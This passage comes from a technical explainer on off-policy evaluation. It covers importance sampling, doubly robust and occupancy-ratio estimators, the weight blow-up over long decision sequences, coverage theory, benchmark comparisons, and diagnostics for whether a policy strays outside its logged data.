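The two policies differ by 0.15 points. With 10,000 records, the typical error of importance sampling is larger than that, so the estimate could easily rank the wrong policy higher. With 300,000 records, the error is about a third of the difference. The direct method did well with little data but came last with more, as expected from a method with low variance and a bias that more data doesn't remove.

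The last row uses a variant by Su and colleagues, which replaces each weight w with λw / (w² + λ). With λ = 64, a weight of 8 becomes 4, while a weight of 0.22 hardly changes. A small λ brings the estimate close to the direct method, and a large one brings it close to the ordinary doubly robust estimator. With 300,000 records, this variant was the most accurate in all three campaigns. With 10,000 records, the direct method was best in the campaigns for men's and women's items, but its errors there were about 0.3 points, larger than the 0.16-point difference between the policies.

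The error depended heavily on λ. In the campaign for all items, it ranged from 0.096 points at λ = 1 to 0.025 at λ = 1,000. An automatic procedure with no access to the policy's true value chose λ = 10,000, which gave an error of 0.032. An analyst with only one log must also choose λ without knowing that value. Saito and colleagues conclude that the field needs a reliable way to choose and tune estimators from the data.

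The experiment was also easier than most real uses. Both policies ran during the same week, so conditions had no time to change between the log and the test. The researchers assume that a click on one item does not depend on the items shown beside it, which may not be true of a list of clothes.

### A larger test without live outcomes

*Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods* (Lefortier, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) uses a log of 103 million ads from the advertising company Criteo. Each ad showed between one and six products, which the system had picked partly at random from a larger pool, and the log included the propensity of the whole selection. The log covered only one policy, so the researchers could not compare their estimates with real results for another. They could still check whether the estimates were consistent, because correct weights average 1.

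Their most distant target policy picked products uniformly at random. The table gives clicks per 10,000 ads, with 99% confidence intervals for importance sampling.

| Products per ad | Behaviour policy's click rate | Importance sampling | Self-normalised | Average weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.6 | 48.0 ± 6.3 | 48.8 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 64.3 | 62.4 ± 58.9 | 72.6 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 126.0 | 58.6 ± 49.2 | 157.3 | 0.37 |

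The estimates are plausible with one product. With five, one method estimates the click rate of random choice at less than half the behaviour policy's, the other estimates it at well above the behaviour policy's, and the average weight is far from 1. There are so many possible selections of five products that most have tiny propensities, and even millions of records contain few of them. Suppose a target policy takes 10% of its actions from a group to which the behaviour policy gave a total probability of one in a billion. A log of a million records will almost certainly contain none of these actions, and the average weight will be about 0.9. If one did appear, its weight of 100 million would raise the average to about 101.

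The confidence intervals fail for the same reason. They are based on the spread of the weights in the log, which is missing the largest weights. For five products, the interval for the average weight was 0.37 ± 0.12, although the true average is 1 by definition. A small standard error is therefore trustworthy only if the log is likely to contain the records with large weights. Proper confidence bounds need further assumptions.

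For this reason, the researchers limited their comparison of trained policies to ads with one product. They trained each policy on a third of these records, tuned it on another third and estimated its value on the rest. The behaviour policy received 53.5 clicks per 10,000 ads. A policy that chose the product with the highest predicted click rate did worse, with an estimated value of 48.4 ± 3.3. POEM, a method that accounts for the variance of the importance sampling estimate during training, had an estimated value of 58.0 ± 3.4, about 8% above the behaviour policy. A policy trained with the doubly robust estimator scored nearly as high, at 57.4, but its interval of ± 14.0 was wide enough to include a large gain or a large loss. The results for POEM are promising, but nobody tested it by showing its ads to real users.

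### Weighting outcomes instead of actions

Large weights are unnecessary when the choice of action barely affects the reward. If users responded equally often to A and B, the unweighted average reward in the log would be the right estimate for any target policy, but importance sampling would still multiply the B records by 8 or 10.

One way to avoid very large weights is to weight groups of actions instead of single actions. Suppose a shop showed a certain jacket 0.1% of the time and jackets in general 20% of the time, and the target policy always shows that jacket. Each record of that jacket would ordinarily get a weight of 1,000. If only the type of product affects sales, the analyst can use every jacket record with a weight of 5, but the estimate is biased if customers care which jacket they see.

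Taufiq, Cornish and colleagues (2023), in *Marginal Density Ratio for Off-Policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits*, go further and ignore the action when they assign the final weight. Their marginal ratio estimator weights a record with outcome y by

(probability of y under the target policy) / (probability of y under the behaviour policy).

For the 80% target, a response has a probability of 0.66 under the target policy and 0.52 in the log, so its weight is about 1.27. A non-response has a weight of 0.34 / 0.48, or about 0.71. These weights are much closer to 1 than the importance-sampling weights of 0.22 and 8. Taufiq and colleagues prove that, if the weights are known exactly, this estimator never has a higher variance than importance sampling. In the example, the standard error would be 0.006 instead of 0.020.

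This calculation requires the 0.66 that the analyst is trying to estimate. Taufiq and colleagues avoid this problem by showing that the weight for an outcome equals the average ordinary weight of all records with that outcome, so the analyst can fit a regression that predicts the ordinary weight from the outcome. The ordinary weights of the 5,200 users who responded add up to 6,600, an average of 1.27.

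With a yes-or-no reward, however, averaging the weights for each outcome gives the same estimate as importance sampling if the same log provides both the weights and the estimate. Multiplying 5,200 responses by their average weight gives 6,600 again. Learning the weights from a second log of 10,000 users would not help either, because the error in the weights would bring the standard error back to about 0.020, compared with 0.014 for importance sampling on all 20,000 records. Any gain has to come from additional data or from assumptions in the regression, such as that the weight changes smoothly with the outcome.

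The experiments are more favourable, with two caveats. Taufiq and colleagues turned seven classification datasets into logs in which each action is a guess at the label and a correct guess earns a reward of 1. Their estimator had the lowest mean squared error on all seven. On a dataset of letters, its error was 0.0018, compared with 0.089 for the direct method and 45 for importance sampling. The true value lies between 0 and 1, so any guess in that range would have a squared error of at most 1. The researchers attribute the figure of 45 to bad estimates of the behaviour policy, which they had to infer from the data, so it is weak evidence about how importance sampling performs on logs with recorded propensities. Their estimator also learned from rewards in a separate training set that plain importance sampling did not use.

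One test used records of twin births to estimate how being the heavier twin affects mortality. With 50 evaluation records, the method's average error was 0.062, compared with 0.092 for importance sampling. With 3,200 records, the errors were 0.061 and 0.067. The method therefore seems most useful when evaluation data are scarce but other data are available for learning the weights.

### What to record and how much to randomise

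All these estimators work better when data collection is planned with them in mind. The most important step is to record the propensity when the decision is made. It is often hard to reconstruct later, since the policy and its inputs may have changed, and estimating it adds another source of error. Thompson sampling does not calculate propensities when it picks an item, so Saito and colleagues computed them by simulation from the policy's stored parameters. Lefortier and colleagues also kept the features of every product that the system could have shown, which are needed to calculate a new policy's probabilities or to apply the direct method. Their dataset includes only a tenth of the ads without clicks, so anyone using it also needs the published sampling rate, without which the click rate would appear almost ten times too high.

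The second step is to randomise some decisions on purpose. *When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (2026) describes a live test of five push messages in which a tenth of the decisions were uniformly random. Each message then had a propensity of at least 2%, so no weight could exceed 50. The loss from randomising may be small. On ZOZOTOWN, the random policy's click rate was 0.15 percentage points below that of Thompson sampling, so giving it a tenth of the traffic would have reduced clicks by about 3%.

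In *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026) ask which behaviour policy gives the most accurate importance sampling estimates. If the analyst knows nothing about the rewards or the future target policy, uniform randomisation is the safest choice in the worst case. But it wastes most of the data when there are many actions and the target policy uses only a few. In one of their simulations, the target policy chose among the ten best of 10,000 possible recommendations. A log of 1,000 records that concentrated on ten promising items gave estimates as accurate as a uniform log of 100,000 records.

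If both the target policy and the average rewards are known, and rewards are 0 or 1, the best propensity for each action is proportional to

π(a|s) × √(average reward of a in s).

The first factor favours actions that the target policy takes, and the second favours actions that earn more. Douglas and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with two actions, one that succeeds 90% of the time and one that succeeds 10% of the time. If the target policy takes the better action only 10% of the time, the formula gives that action a propensity of 25% in the logging policy. The logging policy would then earn 0.30 per decision, compared with 0.18 for the target policy. Its log would also estimate the target policy's value with about a quarter less variance than running the target policy would.

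In plain importance sampling, trying the better action more often gives a more accurate estimate even of a policy that mostly avoids it, because a failure adds zero to the total whatever its weight, while a success adds its full weight. If the analyst counted failures instead of successes, the same formula would give the better action a propensity of about 4%. With a doubly robust estimator and an accurate model, the two actions would be equally noisy, and the best log would follow the target policy. The advice to favour high rewards therefore depends on the estimator, but the log needs to cover the target policy's actions whichever estimator is used. Douglas and colleagues leave other estimators to future work, and their evidence so far consists of proofs and simulations.

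A company often wants to compare several candidates with one log. The formula then uses the square root of the average squared probability across the candidates. If the message service wanted to evaluate both the 20% and the 80% target, it would send B to about 54% of users. With 10,000 users, the standard error would be about 0.007 for each target, instead of 0.006 for one and 0.020 for the other. *Variance-Optimal Counterfactual Policy Design for Sample-Efficient Online A/B Testing* (2026) applies a similar idea to live comparisons of two policies. An ordinary test assigns each user to one policy, which determines the action. In the proposed design, the action probabilities and the estimator are chosen together, because an action that both policies might take provides information about both.

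## Why is scoring harder over long sequences of decisions?

When a trajectory contains several decisions, its importance weight is the product of the weights of the individual decisions. If the two policies differ even slightly at each step, this product soon becomes tiny for most trajectories and enormous for a few, and those few determine the estimate.

### How the weights multiply

Suppose the message service now sends every user a message each day, choosing A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time, independently of earlier choices. The target policy sends B 20% of the time, so each A has a weight of 0.89 and each B a weight of 2. With one decision per user, the effective sample size was 9,000 out of 10,000, or a share of 0.9. Because the choices are independent, the share for a longer sequence is 0.9 to the power of the number of steps. The effective sample size of 10,000 logged sequences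 is therefore about 3,490 at 10 steps, 52 at 50 steps and less than one at 100 steps.

A sequence of 100 messages contains about 10 Bs in the log and about 20 under the target policy. Only about 20 of the 10,000 logged sequences contain 20 or more Bs, but more than half of the target policy's sequences would. A logged sequence with 10 Bs has a weight of 0.03, and one with 20 Bs has a weight of 85.

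The effective sample size shrinks much faster when the target policy differs more from the logging policy. If the target sends B 80% of the time, the effective size of a log of 10,000 sequences falls below one after five steps. If the target sends B 20% of the time, this takes 88 steps.

These figures are based on the average squared weight over all possible logs. An effective sample size calculated from one log can't be below one, and for 100 messages it would usually be several dozen, because the sequences with the largest weights are too rare to appear. Rawat found the same problem in a simulation of counsellors who decide in each period whether to make an extra visit to a family. The exact variance of the trajectory weights is 2.8 for 4 decisions, 256 for 16 and 5.8 billion for 64. When he estimated it from 100,000 simulated trajectories, the estimate was lower for 64 decisions than for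 32, even though the exact variance grows with the number of decisions. The effective sample size is therefore a less reliable warning sign for long trajectories than for single decisions.

### Leaving out later decisions

A message sent on Friday cannot change a response from the previous Monday, so the weight for Monday's response only has to include the decisions up to Monday. Per-decision importance sampling therefore multiplies the reward at step t by w₁ × w₂ × … × wₜ instead of the weight of the whole trajectory, then adds up the weighted rewards in each trajectory and averages over trajectories. It requires overlap and correct propensities, as ordinary importance sampling does, and also a record of when each reward arrived.

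Rawat works through a log of twelve trajectories with four decisions each. The behaviour policy keeps or replaces an engine with equal probability, and the target policy keeps engines with low mileage and replaces the others. Each logged decision has a weight of 2 if it matches the target policy's choice and 0 if it does not. Only one trajectory matches at all four steps, and its weight is 16. Importance sampling on whole trajectories uses only that one and gives an estimate of 2.97, while the true value is 2.05. Per-decision weighting gives 1.84 because it can also use the first reward of four other trajectories, but from the second reward onwards it still depends on that one trajectory.

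For 50 daily messages, where the target policy's value is 27 responses per user, per-decision weighting reduces the standard error from 4.0 to 1.0. The weight on a late reward is still the product of almost all the probability ratios, so the error still grows exponentially with the number of decisions.

### Weighting situations instead of histories

The maintenance crew from the first section replaces 90% of machines regardless of condition, while the target policy keeps good machines and replaces worn ones. Keeping a good machine therefore has a weight of 1 / 0.1 = 10. If every trajectory starts with a good machine, 10,000 trajectories count as about five after four inspections and fewer than one after the fifth.

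But a worn machine is in the same condition however it became worn. The analyst can therefore ignore the earlier decisions and weight each record by the ratio of the two occupancy distributions:

w(s,a) = (target policy's share of time in s taking a) / (log's share).

Keeping a good machine takes up 69.0% of the target policy's discounted time and 9.5% of the crew's, so its weight is about 7.2. Replacing a worn machine takes up 31.0% and 4.2%, so its weight is about 7.3. All other records have a weight of zero. The weighted average reward is 0.53 per period, the target policy's true result. About 14% of the records have nonzero weight, and this share does not shrink as the trajectories get longer.

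The analyst must find these ratios without running the target policy. Let γ be the discount (0.9 in this example), s₀ the starting situation, s′ the next logged situation, and f(s,π) the average of f(s,a) over the target policy's actions in s. The correct ratio satisfies the following equation for every function f:

average over the log of w(s,a) × [f(s,a) − γ × f(s′,π)] = (1 − γ) × average of f(s₀,π).

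In the equation, the time the target policy spends in a situation is the sum of two parts, one from trajectories that start there and one from earlier decisions that lead there. For worn machines, the second part is 0.9 × 0.69 × 0.5 = 0.31, which matches their share of the target policy's time.

In practice, the analyst chooses a set of candidate ratios and a set of test functions f, then looks for the ratio that comes closest to satisfying the equation for all the test functions. This works because, if the test functions include the target policy's true value function, the error in the estimated value is at most the largest violation of the equation divided by 1 − γ. *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation* (Amortila, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2026) restates this result.

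*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (Liu et al., 2018) introduced occupancy weighting for long horizons. Its method estimates the ratio for situations and multiplies it by the weight of the current action, so it still uses propensities. DualDICE (Nachum et al., 2019) estimates the ratio for situations and actions together. Rawat notes that it does not require the behaviour policy to be known.

Both methods assume that the recorded situation contains everything that affects what happens next. Suppose users tire of B after several in a row, but the log does not show what each user received before. Two users in the same recorded situation would respond differently to B, but occupancy weighting would treat them as the same. Methods that multiply the weights over the whole history do not need this assumption.

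Rawat describes how Liao and colleagues analysed a trial of a phone app that suggests physical activity to sedentary adults. The app could send a suggestion at five times a day for 42 days, and did so with a probability of 0.6 whenever the participant was available. For a policy that always sends a suggestion, each match has a weight of 1 / 0.6, so after one day of five decisions the 37 participants in the analysis would count as about three. Liao and colleagues could still compare policies over the long run by using occupancy ratios and fitted values. They estimated that sending suggestions only at home or work was better than sending none by 0.19 on a logarithmic scale of steps, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.02 to 0.40, so the trial did not establish a benefit.

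### Working backwards from the last decision

Fitted Q evaluation extends the direct method to several decisions without using importance weights. It estimates the total future reward of each action, working backwards from the last decision.

1. For the last decision, the analyst fits a model that predicts the reward from the situation and action.
2. For the decision before it, she adds each logged reward to the model's prediction for the next logged situation, averaged over the actions the target policy might take there.
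3. She fits a new model to these sums and repeats step 2 until she reaches the first decision.
4. The estimate is the first decision's predicted value, averaged over the starting situations and the target policy's actions.

If there is no fixed last decision, she discounts the future and repeats the second and third steps until the predictions settle.

Without discounting, keeping a good machine at the last inspection is worth 1, and replacing a worn one is worth −0.5. One inspection earlier, keeping a good machine is worth 1 + (1 − 0.5) / 2 = 1.25, because half of good machines become worn. Replacing a worn machine is worth −0.5 + 1 = 0.5. With three inspections left, a good machine is therefore worth 1 + (1.25 + 0.5) / 2 = 1.875.

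The method works even if the crew never followed the target policy for three inspections in a row, because it can combine a record of keeping a good machine from one trajectory with a record of replacing a worn one from another. This makes much better use of the log, but it relies on the fitted models and on the same assumption about recorded situations as occupancy weighting. Any error in the prediction for a later inspection becomes part of the data used to fit the predictions for earlier ones.

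A related approach fits a model of the environment and uses it to simulate the target policy. When there are only a few distinct situations and the estimates are simple averages, this gives the same result as fitted Q evaluation. In more complex environments, small errors in the simulated transitions can lead the simulation into situations that would never occur.

### Combining weights with fitted values

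The doubly robust estimator also extends to several decisions. Let q be the fitted value of an action, and v(s) its average over the target policy's actions in situation s. Working backwards through each trajectory, the estimate is

estimate from step t = v(sₜ) + wₜ × (rₜ + estimate from step t+1 − q(sₜ,aₜ)).

If the propensities are correct, the result is unbiased even if q is wrong. But the correction at each step is still multiplied by the weights of all earlier steps. A perfect q removes the prediction error but not the randomness of rewards and transitions, which the weights also amplify.

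The next table shows standard errors for the daily messages with the 20% target and a log of 10,000 sequences. The doubly robust row assumes a perfect model, and the occupancy row assumes that the ratio is known.

| | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target policy's value | 5.4 | 27 | 54 |
| Whole-trajectory weights | 0.085 | 4.0 | 111 |
| Per-decision weights | 0.049 | 1.0 | 15 |
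| Doubly robust | 0.021 | 0.21 | 3.0 |
| Occupancy ratio | 0.019 | 0.041 | 0.059 |
| Fitted Q evaluation | 0.016 | 0.036 | 0.051 |
| Running the target policy on 10,000 users | 0.016 | 0.035 | 0.050 |

The last two estimators do almost as well as a live test, but only because earlier messages have no effect in this example. If unrecorded earlier messages did matter, both could be biased, and only the three methods that multiply weights would still be right on average.

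Rawat compared seven estimators on the home-visit problem, which has only five situations and two actions. With 500 trajectories of 64 decisions, the typical error as a fraction of the true value was 0.03 for the direct method (here equivalent to fitted Q evaluation) and 0.13 for occupancy weighting. The error was 1.2 for the doubly robust estimator, 2.1 for per-decision weighting and 2.8 for whole-trajectory weighting. Self-normalising the doubly robust estimator's weights reduced its error to 0.21.

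He then gave the methods wrong inputs on trajectories of 16 decisions. With a wrong model, the direct method's typical error was 0.41, while the doubly robust estimator's was 0.78 even with the correct propensities. The correction removed the bias but added a larger random error. With wrong propensities and the right model, the doubly robust estimator's typical error was 6.4, although its estimates averaged close to the truth. Over many steps, double robustness therefore protects against bias much better than against a bad estimate from a single log.

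*A Review of Causal Decision Making* (2025) also warns that the variance of doubly robust estimators can grow exponentially with the number of steps. It cites Double Reinforcement Learning, a method by Kallus and Uehara that replaces the product of weights with occupancy ratios and combines these ratios with fitted values. If the recorded situation is complete, this method can avoid the exponential growth while still correcting errors in the fitted values.

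### Measuring coverage

The concentrability coefficient, the largest occupancy ratio over all situations and actions, measures how well a log covers a target policy. In the machine example it is 7.3, the ratio for replacing worn machines. If the crew had never replaced a worn machine, the coefficient would be infinite. In the daily messages example it is 2 at any horizon, because the target policy sends B twice as often as the log does. The largest weight of a whole trajectory, however, is 2 to the power of the horizon.

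A maximum can be misleading when the worst-covered situation hardly matters. Suppose the target policy spends 1% of its time in a situation that takes up 0.01% of the log, and the log matches it closely everywhere else. The concentrability coefficient is 100, the ratio of those two shares. A less strict measure averages the squared ratio over the log, which equals the sum of (target share)² / (log share) over all situations. This gives about 2, with 0.01² / 0.0001 = 1 from the badly covered situation and about 1 from everything else. For the machine, the two measures nearly agree, at 7.3 and 7.26.

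With images or patient charts, almost every situation is unique, so no log can cover each of them separately. An analyst then describes situations and actions by a list of numbers, known as features, and assumes that the value is a weighted sum of them. The usual measure of linear coverage asks whether the log contains enough variation in the direction of the target policy's average features. If f̄ is the list of those averages and Σ is the matrix of average products of features in the log, it is

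f̄ᵀ × Σ⁻¹ × f̄.

If each situation-action pair has its own feature, this formula reduces to the average squared ratio. With fewer features, coverage can be much better, because records of different situations help estimate the same coefficients. This benefit depends on the linear assumption.

### When coverage and a good model are not enough

A log that covers the features and a model class that contains the true value function are sufficient for an accurate estimate in single-step prediction problems, but not over many steps. Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020) proved this in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* In their hardest problems, the values are exactly linear and the log covers all features well, yet every method needs a number of records that grows exponentially with the horizon.

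An example with one feature shows how this can happen. Suppose each situation has a score between 0 and 1, and its value is a coefficient times the score, with a different coefficient at each step. The log contains only situations with a score of 0.5, and from each of them the target policy moves to a situation with a score of 1. The log seems to cover the feature, since any score above zero is enough to determine the coefficient. But in fitted Q evaluation, half of each coefficient must equal the reward plus the whole of the next one:

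0.5 × (coefficient at step t) = reward + 1 × (coefficient at step t+1).

An error in the last coefficient therefore doubles at each earlier step. An error of 0.001 becomes 0.5 after nine doublings and 524 after 19. Random error shrinks only with the square root of the number of records, so the analyst would need about 260,000 times as much data to offset nine doublings.

The log in this example has no situations with a score of 1, so its concentrability coefficient is infinite. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) showed in *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation* that even a bounded coefficient does not solve the problem in general. They studied training a policy from a log, and found problems with bounded concentrability and a correct model class in which the number of records needed grows with the number of distinct situations. That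 number can be exponential in the number of variables that describe a situation, so a large enough log would be impossible to collect for camera images.

These are worst cases, and Amortila and colleagues looked for a measure that distinguishes easy problems from hard ones. They studied LSTDQ, a standard method that solves for all the coefficients at once. Its solution makes the difference between each prediction and the reward plus the next prediction average zero when multiplied by any feature. They prove that, for large logs, the main part of the error is at most proportional to

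√(C × log(1/δ) / n) / (1 − γ)²,

where rewards lie between 0 and 1, n is the number of records, δ is the allowed probability of failure, and C is a measure they call feature-dynamics coverage. The factor 1 / (1 − γ) acts as an effective horizon, so the error grows with a power of the horizon as long as C stays moderate.

To calculate C, they predict the next features from the current ones with the best linear formula for the log, then apply that formula repeatedly from the start. C is the linear coverage of the features this process visits. With a single feature that grows by a factor g at each step, and a start that resembles the log, C is

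((1 − γ) / (1 − γ × g))².

For γ = 0.9, this factor is 1 if the feature stays the same on average, 3.3 if it grows by 5% per step and 100 if it grows by 10%. Reaching the same accuracy takes about 100 times as many records in the last case as in the first, even though the log matches the starting situations perfectly.

Adding the assumption of Bellman completeness usually removes the obstacle. A model class is complete if, whenever the analyst uses one of its functions to predict future value, the reward plus that prediction is also a function in the class. In the example with scores, completeness would require the next score to be proportional to the current one. A score of 0.5 leads to 1, so a score of 1 would have to lead to 2, which is outside the allowed range. Completeness therefore rules out the example and its repeated doubling. Amortila and colleagues prove that under completeness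 their measure C equals ordinary linear coverage, so a log that covers the target policy's average features is then enough.

Completeness requires more than containing the correct value function, and enlarging the model class does not always help, because each added function brings new predictions that the class must also contain. In practice, completeness holds at best approximately. Bai, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Functional Critics for Off-Policy Actor-Critic*, prove a guarantee under approximate completeness that requires coverage only of the features relevant to the target policy. Their bound multiplies the squared approximation error by the coverage measure, so a slightly incomplete class can still cause large errors when coverage is poor.

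LSTDQ can also work without completeness if the target policy is close enough to the behaviour policy. Another option is to assume that the candidate ratios include the correct occupancy ratio (or another one that satisfies the balance equation for all test functions), and that the test functions include the true value function. This replaces completeness with a second modelling assumption, which may be easier to satisfy in some problems. *Fitted Occupancy-Ratio Evaluation without Bellman Completeness* (2026) belongs to this line of work.

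### Which methods win in benchmarks?

*Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Voloshin, Le and colleagues, 2021) compared 33 methods in eight simulated environments, with horizons from 2 to 1,000 decisions. The study's software, the Caltech OPE Benchmarking Suite, lets researchers change the horizon, the amount of data and the difference between the policies separately. No method was consistently best. The most successful was MAGIC, which uses a doubly robust correction for part of a trajectory and fitted values for the rest. Combined with fitted Q evaluation, it came within 10% of the best result in 30% of the conditions. Fitted Q evaluation alone did so in 23.7% and Liu's occupancy weighting in 19%.

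| Conditions | Did well | Did badly |
|---|---|---|
| Little data | Fitted Q evaluation | Doubly robust methods, if propensities had to be estimated |
| Long horizon, very different policies, few distinct situations | Occupancy weighting, fitted Q evaluation | Importance sampling |
| Important information missing from the recorded situation | Doubly robust methods | Fitted Q evaluation and other direct methods |
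| Camera-like images and long horizon | Fitted Q evaluation | Learned model of the environment |

Voloshin and colleagues compared the effects of longer trajectories and greater differences between policies. They started with short trajectories and similar policies, then raised the largest possible trajectory weight by the same amount in two ways. Lengthening the trajectories made the estimates about 10 times less accurate, while making the target policy more different from the logging policy made them about 100 times less accurate. An analyst may therefore gain more by evaluating a target policy closer to the logging policy than by shortening the trajectories. In the hardest environment, a racing game with 1,000 decisions per trajectory, none of the direct methods clearly beat the plain average of the log's rewards.

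Fitted Q evaluation did less well in a newer comparison. *STITCH-OPE* (Goli, Gimelfarb and colleagues, 2025) tested several methods on simulated robots and classic control problems, with ten target policies of varying skill in each environment. The table shows how well each method ranked the ten policies, where 1 is the correct order, 0 is no better than chance and −1 is the reverse order.

| Environment | Decisions | Fitted Q | Doubly robust | Importance sampling | Occupancy ratio | Learned model | STITCH-OPE |
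|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 768 | 0.17 | 0.69 | −0.06 | −0.09 | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Walker2d | 768 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| HalfCheetah | 768 | −0.03 | −0.48 | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.87 |
| Pendulum | 196 | 0.89 | 0.72 | −0.60 | −0.40 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| Acrobot | 256 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.82 |

Each older method except the learned model failed badly in at least one environment. The occupancy ratio ranked the HalfCheetah policies well but was useless for Acrobot, while fitted Q evaluation did the opposite. Goli and colleagues took the robots' target policies from the Deep OPE benchmark (Fu and colleagues, 2021). They also cite it as evidence that occupancy-ratio methods do poorly on complex tasks unless the behaviour policy is a noisy version of the target policy.

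STITCH-OPE uses a diffusion model to generate short pieces of trajectories. It steers the generated actions towards those the target policy favours and, more weakly, away from those the behaviour policy favours. It then joins the pieces end to end and scores the resulting trajectories with a learned reward function. In the bound on its error, the exponential factor depends on the length of a piece instead of the length of the trajectory. In tests, pieces of eight decisions worked best, and the method came first in 11 of 15 comparisons of accuracy, ranking and choice of the best policy. But its developers ran these tests, all in simulations of physical systems. The method also still needs overlap, and may generate impossible trajectories without it.

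Goli and colleagues also varied the horizon for the hopping robot from 128 to 1,000 decisions, scaling all errors by one common range. Every method's error grew, partly because longer trajectories have larger total rewards. The ranking of the methods is more informative. At 128 decisions, importance sampling was second only to STITCH-OPE. By 256, it had fallen behind the doubly robust estimator and the other two methods that generate trajectories. Fitted Q evaluation ranked last at every horizon, although it had been among the most reliable methods in the earlier benchmark.

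An analyst with one log can't run such a comparison because she doesn't know the target policy's true value. Voloshin and colleagues point out that this also makes it impractical to tune a method's settings, and they call for a systematic way to choose between estimators. *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments* (2026) addresses this problem.

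## How can one tell before release that a policy has left its logs?

An analyst who can't run the target policy can still compare it with the log. For each logged situation, she can calculate which actions the target policy would choose and how often the behaviour policy chose them. Like the effective sample size, these comparisons don't require rewards.

### What the weights show

Suppose the message service has three candidate policies and the same log of 10,000 users, of whom 90% received A and 10% received B. The first policy sends B to 20% of users, and the second sends it to 80%. The third sends A to 50%, B to 20%, and C, a new message that does not appear in the log, to 30%.

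| Check | 20% B | 80% B | 30% C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean weight | 1 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Largest weight | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Effective sample size | 9,000 | 1,550 | 7,230 |
| KL divergence of the target policy from the log | 0.04 | 1.36 | infinite |
| AUC of a classifier | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Target actions missing from the log | 0% | 0% | 30% |

With correct propensities, the mean weight is, on average, the share of the target policy's actions that the behaviour policy could have taken. It is 0.7 for the third candidate because the logs contain no records of C. Its random error here is only about 0.004, so chance can't explain the gap. A mean several standard errors away from 1 points to missing actions or wrong propensities. If the service recorded a propensity of 0.2 for B when the true one was 0.1, the mean for the 80% target would be about 0.63. But random error can hide a small gap, and over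 long trajectories the mean is usually below 1 even with full overlap, because the largest weights are too rare to appear. The analyst has to calculate the mean before self-normalising the weights, because self-normalised weights always have a mean of exactly 1.

**The largest weight** is easiest to judge as a share of the total. Lee et al. (2026), in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, tested treatment policies for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, on the records of 500 patients. For the policy they proposed, one patient had two thirds of the total weight, so a weighted estimate would mostly reflect what happened to that patient. The largest weight can look harmless even when the log lacks records it should contain, as with the third candidate, where it is 2.

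There is no agreed threshold for effective sample size. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), a study of stroke treatment, cites a rule of thumb that it should be at least 10% of the records. Its own policy had 93.6 effective patients out of 44,894, or 0.21%. *Smart Imitator*, a study of sepsis, treats an effective sample size of 860 as strong agreement with clinicians, although that is only 2.3% of the 37,915 for the clinicians' own policy. A high value can also be misleading. The third candidate has 7,230 effective records, but those records contain no information about 30% of its decisions.

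**Tail of the weights.** The largest weight in a log may be small only because the log is short, so a Pareto tail diagnostic measures how quickly the largest weights fall off. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) uses a version for language-model systems that takes the k largest weights and averages log(weight / k-th largest weight). If the five largest weights are 100, 40, 20, 12 and 10, the result is 0.91. A value of 0.5 or more suggests a distribution with infinite variance, for which the usual standard errors are meaningless. In practice, the analyst would use the top 1% to 5% of weights and check that the result is stable across that range. The diagnostic can't detect an action that is missing from the log, because such an action has no weights. It is also less informative when a minimum propensity limits the weights, and estimates can still be poor in that case.

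**Divergence between the policies.** The KL divergence in the table is an average over the target policy's actions, so it is infinite if the target policy takes any action that the behaviour policy never takes. An average over the log's actions leaves out C, so it gives only 0.46 for the third candidate. *Causal Judge Evaluation* uses a symmetric measure that sums √(behaviour probability × target probability) over the actions, so 1 means the policies are identical and 0 means they don't overlap. It gives 0.71 for the 80% target and 0.81 for the third candidate, so the third candidate looks closer to the log even though the log has no data on C. No universal threshold separates safe finite divergences from dangerous ones, and an average over all users can hide a small group for whom the policies disagree completely.

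The analyst can train a classifier to tell the target policy's actions from the logged ones. She pairs each logged situation once with its logged action and once with an action drawn from the target policy, then tests the trained classifier on new records. The AUC is the probability that it ranks a random target pair above a random logged pair, so 0.5 means it does no better than chance and 1 means it separates them perfectly. With equal numbers of each kind, an ideal classifier's odds that a pair came from the target policy equal the pair's importance weight, so the method is useful when nobody recorded the propensities. For B under the 80% target, those odds would be 8 to 1. But the AUC is lower for the third candidate than for the 80% target, even though only the third has actions with no data. The analyst therefore also needs to look for individual pairs that the classifier assigns to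 the target policy with near certainty. A low AUC is reassuring only if the classifier could have found the differences.

### Missing actions and unfamiliar situations

The most direct check is to list the actions the target policy would take in each situation and count how often each pairing appears in the log. If the behaviour policy never takes some of those actions, the log has deficient support, also called a failure of overlap.

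For the third candidate, A and B contribute 0.25 + 0.14 = 0.39 responses per user. C could add anything from 0 to 0.30, so the value lies between 0.39 and 0.69. Importance sampling would give the bottom of this range, as it did for the new users who never received B. The self-normalised estimate would be 0.56. The service can send C to a few users, evaluate a policy that doesn't use C, or report the whole range.

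Counting doesn't work if every situation is unique, as with patient charts. An analyst can instead calculate a leverage score, which applies the linear coverage measure from the previous section to one situation and is high when that situation's features are unlike those in the log. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines this score with the effective sample size and a measure of the weight tail in a release test for a small simulated grid. A policy trained on 5,000 random trajectories failed all three checks because it went to places that random movement rarely reached. Adding 200 trajectories from near those places tripled the effective sample size, and the policy passed. The example is artificial, but it illustrates how a little targeted data can help more than a lot of data from elsewhere. However, collecting the targeted data required running a version of the new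 policy, which may be unacceptable in a hospital.

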